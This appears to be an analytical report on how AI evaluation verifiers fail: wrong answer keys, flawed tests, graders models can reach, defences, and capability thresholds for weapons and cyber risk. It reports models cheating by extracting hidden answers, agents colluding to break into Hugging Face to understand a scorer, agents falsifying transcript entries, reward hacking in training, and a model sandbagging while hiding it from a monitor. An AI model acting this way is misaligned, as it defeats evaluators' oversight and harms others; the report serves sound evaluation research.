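*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that if a system draws independent answers to a question until one passes, the chance that the passing answer is right stays the same however many it draws. But a model that learns from each verdict can move towards whatever passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which looks for faults in verifiers before training begins, points out that repeated feedback on which attempts earned a reward is enough for this to happen.

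*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. An automated attacker looked for repairs that were known to be wrong but would still pass. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts.

Even without any search, a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. One verifier in the survey had no answer key and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If the weak model were wrong on 80% of questions and the strong one on 30%, the verifier would accept wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions from either model (0.80 × 0.32 ≈ 0.26 and 0.30 × 0.83 ≈ 0.25). It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

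A verdict can be wrong because the answer key is wrong, the test doesn't match the task, or the model can read or change the grader.

### Wrong answer keys

The main part of FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 4, consists of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, each with a known answer. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader marks the answer right or wrong.

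According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |

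Of the 350 problems, 147 (42%) had errors in the stored answer or in the wording of the question, and either kind could cause a model that solved the problem to be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores are higher on the new version, while the ranking of models is similar. We would expect both results if the old version had marked some correct answers wrong for every model. If every error had affected the answer, a model that solved every problem would have scored only 58%. On the new version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

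A model can't easily exploit a wrong answer key if it submits one answer per problem and gets no verdict. To match a wrong answer, it has to make the same mistake as the problem's author or have seen the stored answer. Evaluators could therefore use the old wrong answers as a simple check for leaks, although a model might make some natural mistakes independently. This would be useful for FrontierMath, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

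Even with a correct key, the grader must still accept correct answers written in a different form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. In an audit reported by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key.

### Tests that check too little or too much

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. They targeted code that the existing tests didn't cover and generated plausible but wrong repairs to see which ones passed. The new tests rejected about 20% of the repairs that had previously passed, so the original tests had checked too little to be sound. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

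OpenAI looked at failures on the same benchmark and found mostly the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws:

- 35.5% had tests that required a particular way of writing the repair. One test called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
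- 18.8% had tests for work that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

Most of these flaws make the verifier reject correct work, which makes it less complete. In a test for a dangerous skill, this may be the worse kind of error, because it leads the evaluator to underestimate the model. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more.

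Harder tasks were more likely to have tests that demanded unstated details. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged this problem in 13% of the repair tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, 25% of those expected to take 15 minutes to an hour, and 58% of those expected to take longer. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 45 tasks (95% interval 43% to 71%). Among these longest tasks, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 68% of the unflagged tasks but only 16% of the flagged ones. An evaluator could easily mistake failures caused by faulty tests for a limit of the models' ability.

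An overly strict test can end up measuring what a model has read. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description left out. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their original fixes from memory.

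OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. In eight months, the share of its 731 public tasks that frontier models could solve had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

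The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was a test that let incomplete work pass. Most of the other faults would cause correct work to fail. But if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. On those tasks, it may have submitted incomplete work, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original repair.

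Finding these faults took a lot of expert time. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. OpenAI had also had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems before it selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

### Graders that the model can reach

A good answer key and a good test don't help much if the model can find the answers or change the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

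In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

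| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

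METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, relayed by CSIS, the agents obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys.

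Many of the agents involved had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the flaw they had to use gave no way to exploit the target. An agent can pass such a task only by cheating, so a broken task may encourage a persistent model to attack the grader, as well as lowering its score. Evaluators can try to remove impossible tasks from an ordinary benchmark, but they can't do this reliably for unsolved problems, because nobody knows which ones have solutions.

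Breaking into a company is strong evidence that the agents could hack, even if the scorer would have recorded it as cheating or not recorded it at all. Cheating is weaker evidence of ability in other domains. For example, a model that alters its score on a biology test has shown some computer skill, but we still don't know how much biology it knows.

### Defences and their costs

Changing the secret for every attempt, as ExploitBench does, prevents a model from reusing what it learned earlier. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, applies the same idea to code that has to run fast. Its verifiers generate new inputs at grading time and use different ones to check correctness and speed, so a program can't return stored results. But the evaluator must be able to check the result for each new input. For tasks above expert level, that usually means planting the answer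 or choosing a problem whose answer is easy to check.

Limiting feedback also helps. A model trying to guess a fixed 20-digit number might need 10^20 guesses if the grader reports only pass or fail, but at most 200 if the grader also reports how many of the leading digits are right. Lee and Brumley's grader reports only which flags an exploit has earned. But real attackers learn from their targets' responses, so a test with very little feedback could understate what a model can do.

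A model that can change the program it is attacking can make the attack succeed on that copy, so graders should run the submission on an untouched copy. Lee and Brumley provide nine pre-built versions of V8 for each bug. Each set of nine takes up about 80 gigabytes, or roughly 3.3 terabytes for all 41 bugs. Storage is cheap compared with expert labour, but keeping old software working exactly as it did takes careful preparation.

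The grader should be out of the model's reach. *Multi-step SWE*'s verifiers stop the agent's programs before calculating the score, and they build the timing software themselves so that the agent can't alter it. In 56 of the tasks, the agent has no access to the public internet. This makes the test less realistic, since a real programmer or attacker would be online. Isolation also depends on software that may have flaws, and a model that is very good at finding flaws is the hardest to contain.

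*Multi-step SWE* attacked its own verifiers before using them. This can reveal many faults, but *Before the Model Learns the Bug* cautions that a false-accept rate of zero on the cases tried doesn't mean a rate of zero for all possible answers. A model above expert level might think of attacks that the verifiers' developers didn't.

Reading the transcript of an attempt can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the score. METR's Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI models, and its main evidence included about 1,300 transcripts. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on experiments. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, though all on a small scale. Reviewers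 therefore need a separate record that the model can't change.

Another defence is a second verifier that the model never gets feedback from. If the first verifier's score keeps rising and the second's doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the first verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models as the second verifier for medical and scientific answers. With a cheap training verifier, which agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model later lost a quarter of its earlier gain. A more expensive verifier with 92% agreement reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

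The second verifier has to make different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. A stricter second verifier can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that when Yu and colleagues inspected their own new tests, they found tests tied to details of the original repair in 53 of the 500 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before reporting their main results. Even a good second verifier becomes less useful if developers keep choosing models by their scores on it, because they are then optimising against it too.

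### A good test can also train the skill

Developers can use an automatic verifier to train a model as well as test it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used its verifier to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. The agent learned to include increasingly complex code in its answers, which led the language model that did part of the grading to accept wrong answers. *Gaia2* had to add another check.

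A common training method called GRPO shows why this happens. The model makes several attempts at a task, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The method then compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing attempt has an advantage of about 2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38. Training makes attempts like the passing one more likely, whether it solved the task or fooled the verifier. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier for arithmetic wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% when the verifier did not have this fault.

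Random mistakes do much less harm, because a model can't learn to cause them. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers at rate c and wrong ones at rate f, regardless of the answers' other features. The strength of the training signal is then proportional to c − f. In another experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct.

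A verifier with c = 60% and f = 40% would be almost useless as a test for rare successes. If 1% of attempts were right, only about 1.5% of the attempts it accepted would be right. A verifier can therefore be far too unreliable to certify a dangerous skill and still be good enough to train it. Training with such an unreliable verifier doesn't always work, though. A different model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) finds that tolerance of such errors depends on how finely the reward is graded and on the training algorithm.

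This makes it harder to decide whether to publish a verifier. Lee and Brumley released all of ExploitBench's code and software packages. Outsiders can check the grader and repeat the tests, but a developer could also use the code to train a model to write exploits. Keeping a benchmark private, however, makes its errors harder to find. Yu and colleagues could expose the gaps in SWE-bench Verified because its tests were public. Outsiders had little chance to find FrontierMath's errors because only 12 of its problems are public.

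Publication matters most when developers don't have a good verifier. AddressSanitizer has been available for years, so publishing another set of known software bugs probably adds little. A cheap program that could reliably judge harmful biological designs would be much more dangerous to release, because it could supply the training signal that developers now lack.

An evaluator could publish the grader's general design, its measured error rates and some retired tasks, while showing the current tasks and the grading program only to independent auditors. For benchmarks published online, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers filter the material out of their training data. These measures help prevent accidental training, but they won't stop a developer who wants to train on the tasks.

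## What can evaluators conclude where no good verifier exists?

No program can judge a complete weapon design, months of open-ended research or an AI's chances of surviving for a year on other people's machines. Evaluators still have to decide how dangerous a model is in these areas. They can check parts of the task, run trials with people or ask experts. Developers can also set a precautionary threshold, which means adding safeguards before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous.

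### Passing every part of a task

If a model passes each of a task's five steps 80% of the time in separate tests, and success at each step is independent of the others, it has about a 33% chance of completing the whole task. The same calculation applies to the five parts of a weapon design.

But separate tests can't show whether the steps are independent. Imagine 100 attempts at the whole task in which the model fails each step 20 times. If it fails all five steps in the same 20 attempts, it completes the other 80. If it fails a different step in each group of 20, the failures cover all 100 attempts and it never completes the task. In general, for steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ:

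1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ chance of completing every step ≤ lowest of p₁ to pₙ

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For five steps, this gives:

| Success at each step | Whole task, if independent | Whole task, for any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0% to 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% to 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 75% to 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% to 99% |

An evaluator can therefore conclude very little from five scores of 80%, while five scores of 99% are almost as good as a test of the whole task. Longer tasks require even higher scores. For a 32-step attack like the one in AISI's simulated network, 95% at each step guarantees nothing about the overall success rate, and 99% at each step guarantees only 68% overall.

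These limits assume one try at each step. With three independent tries, a model that succeeds on 80% of tries would pass a step 99.2% of the time and all five steps about 96% of the time. But the model can only retry a step if it notices that the step has failed. An attacker usually knows at once whether a stolen password works, while a laboratory worker may learn only weeks later that an early step went wrong.

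The limits also assume that each step is as hard in the real task as in its test. An evaluator usually starts each test with correct materials, but in the real task the model has to continue from its own earlier work, including any mistakes.

Splitting up the task also makes it easier for the model, because the evaluator has already decided which steps are needed and in what order. If the model could work out the steps and their order only half the time, its chance of completing the five-step task would fall from 33% to 16%, assuming independence.

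Irregular's cyber tests suggest how large the gap can be. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on single network attacks but only 27% on longer scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, according to figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The longer scenarios may also contain harder steps, so we can't attribute the whole gap to joining steps together.

A model that scores low on a necessary step can't often complete the task alone, but it may still help someone who already has the missing skill. CSIS therefore recommends that evaluators specify the actor and what that actor already has. A model that can't guide laboratory work may be of little use to a novice but very useful to a state laboratory with its own technicians.

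### Measuring a person with a model

An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with an AI model and people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends adding a third condition, in which the model works alone, and defines uplift as a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with AI / performance without AI

If 10% of people succeed with a search engine and 30% succeed with the model, the ratio of success rates is 3. If the model succeeds 60% of the time on its own, people are using much less than its full ability, but a trial that compares only the two groups of people would miss this. Laboratory trials usually can't test the model alone because it can't handle the equipment.

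A trial's result depends on whether participants know what to ask, recognise bad advice and have the skill to follow good advice. A trial with novices therefore suits a threat model in which novices misuse AI. It provides much less evidence about experts, and almost none about an AI that acts without people.

The ratio can also mislead on its own. Raising success from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a ratio of 5 but adds only four successes per 1,000 people. Raising it from 40% to 80% gives a ratio of 2 but adds 400. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that AI has given people a new capability. In a small trial, though, the absence of successes may be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI were 2%, a group of 76 people would have no successes about 22% of the time.

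The paper argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters, instead of the usual 80%. Its example of such an uplift is a fivefold increase in the success rate. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group succeeded. At that baseline, a trial needs about 53 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 530 to detect a doubling. Their trial had about 76 per group, enough to detect a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

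Large trials take months to plan, run and analyse, and developers release new models in the meantime. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crossed a limit. This would be much faster, but a formula that uses three benchmarks needs trial results from at least three models to fit, and many more to estimate its error. The formula would also fail once new models got nearly full marks on the benchmarks.

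### Tests that can only reassure

In 2024, the researcher Luca Righetti pointed out that it is reassuring when a model fails an easy test of dangerous capabilities, such as a biology quiz, but passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A model that passes may be unable to work out why an experiment failed. Even if it can do that for an expert, it may be unable to help a novice who doesn't know what to ask. If it does help novices with a laboratory exercise, critics can still object that making a weapon is harder.

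Each time a model passes a test, developers respond with a harder one. Righetti worried that models would soon match experts on every available test, but that decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

To see why both easy and hard tests are useful, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. With invented pass rates, the results would change that estimate as follows:

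| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 11% | 1% |
| Hard | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6% |

If a model fails the easy test, that is reassuring, but passing it barely changes the estimate of how dangerous the model is. Passing the hard test is strong evidence of danger, but a model that fails it may still be dangerous, and considerable doubt remains.

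Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, offered funding in 2025 for tests that could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks. It was concerned that many AI policies depend on such tests. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer agrees in advance to take costly action if its model reaches a threshold. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can accept the same commitment, but only if they trust the test.

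Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts for days or longer and include the hardest parts of a threat. A high score should require a model to identify the steps and join them without supervision. Tests of cyber offence should cover a whole attack and compare the model with particular kinds of attackers.

Righetti's ideal biology test is a trial in which novices try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish in three months. Each would have $50,000, and half would have AI mentors. With 100 participants, the budgets alone would total $5 million, the top of Open Philanthropy's expected range for a single grant. If many people succeeded with AI and few without it, the result would be hard to dismiss. If most people succeeded in both groups, the task would be alarmingly easy, but restricting AI would do little to reduce the danger.

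Harder tests would help settle arguments about whether a model is dangerous, but they make poor early warnings. A model might help some people cause harm before it could pass a test hard enough to convince sceptics.

### Relying on experts

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and depends largely on whether a model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop them.

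Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, considers this probably right. But it notes that the decision rests mostly on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

If one in five qualified chemists would recognise a serious danger, a panel of three would miss it about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), and a panel of ten would miss it about 11% of the time. Even a large panel may miss an unfamiliar danger if its members have similar training.

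The review also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any outside assessment of these risks, although the company gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomy. The review suggests letting an independent assessor see all the unpublished evidence and ask questions. The assessor could then check whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the experts' comments, but not whether the experts were right.

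Experts also help set the pass marks for automatic tests. OpenAI's Critical level in biology covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. Its four tests for this level compare a model's predictions with laboratory measurements withheld from the model:

| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Pass mark |
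|---|---|---|
| Assembly of a gene-therapy virus's shell | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of non-replicating test viruses into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, and its host's DNA | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

A program can score the predictions reliably, but no measurement shows what score would mean a model is dangerous. OpenAI based the last three pass marks partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and describes them as difficult to set. If it had set the first of these three at 0.5 instead of 0.6, Astra would have passed that test.

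Low scores are also reassuring only if the model is trying to do well. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that held back.

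### Acting before there is proof

A precautionary threshold lets a developer act while the evidence is uncertain. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them.

"We cannot rule it out" describes the evidence, and doesn't mean that the model is probably dangerous. It can still be enough to justify action. Suppose p is the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, L is the expected harm if it does, r is the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C is their cost. The safeguards are worth having if:

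p > C / (r × L)

If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent half of an expected $10 billion in harm, they are worth having if p is above 1%. An expert who puts p at 5% and one who puts it at 60% should both support them. If some experts put it at 0.1%, though, the disagreement affects the decision, and the developer needs better evidence.

Safeguards also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic removed the right blocks, most of the original blocks had been stopping acceptable work. Without a good verifier, a developer may have to keep blocking harmless work for years because it can't establish that the precaution is unnecessary.

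### How OpenAI decided

OpenAI's framework has a High level below Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI began treating models as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026, both times as a precaution.

It still described the biology decision as precautionary for Astra in September 2026. The evidence included four sets of questions about laboratory work, with pass marks based on expert scores:

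| Question set | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory methods | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory methods | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model. Astra passed three of the four this way, and would have passed two if refusals counted as wrong. The difference comes from the 60 questions on hands-on knowledge, where Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong and declined to answer 16 fully. Leaving out those 16 would give it 86%, still a pass, so counting refusals as correct seems reasonable here.

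But these are the easy kind of test, and OpenAI says two of the sets may no longer distinguish between strong models. It adds that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. OpenAI also rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in biology, High but not Critical.

OpenAI reached its cyber decision much faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

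The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, while experts supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a web browser. The experts then found that the tested version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained administrator-level control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

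OpenAI also cited a perfect score on ExploitBench, which is weaker evidence because Astra's training data included some old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and used another that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a newer set of 20 vulnerabilities. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

These exploits prove that Astra can break into some hardened systems, but it is harder to confirm that it meets the threshold. One way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems without human help, and it isn't clear that a browser and an operating system count as many. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and broke into no fully hardened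 target. OpenAI's test gave Astra internet access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's didn't give it public internet access, which may explain some of the difference. I think OpenAI was right to call the model Critical, because waiting for an agreed meaning of "many" would have delayed the safeguards without making anyone safer.

OpenAI took 25 days to replace "cannot rule out" with a firm finding in cybersecurity. In biology, its High designation was still precautionary after 14 months. An expert can run an exploit and see whether it works, but confirming that a model helps novices requires a long trial with people.

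### How Anthropic decided

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The main argument was that its performance differed only modestly from that of Mythos 5.1, and that it hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that earlier model. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

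Comparing models is much cheaper than assembling a new panel of experts for every release. thezvi finds the approach sensible in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on an earlier model judged in a similar way. But small improvements can accumulate. If each of ten models were 3% better than the last and its developer called every pair "similar", the tenth would be 34% better than the starting model. This is a minor concern for Opus 5.5 because experts had assessed Mythos 5.1 directly, but it would grow if Anthropic kept comparing new models without new expert assessments.

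However, any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over. The outside reviewers suspect that Anthropic's RNA design test understated that model's ability, because the model was limited to one million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), worth about $50. They estimate that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources.

The wording of the threshold also affects the verdict. CB-2 used to focus on help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic changed the criterion to whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new standard sounds harder to meet.

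In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have met the threshold under the old wording. A developer that changes a threshold should judge at least the next model against both versions, so that outsiders can tell whether the verdict depends on the model's abilities or on the new definition.
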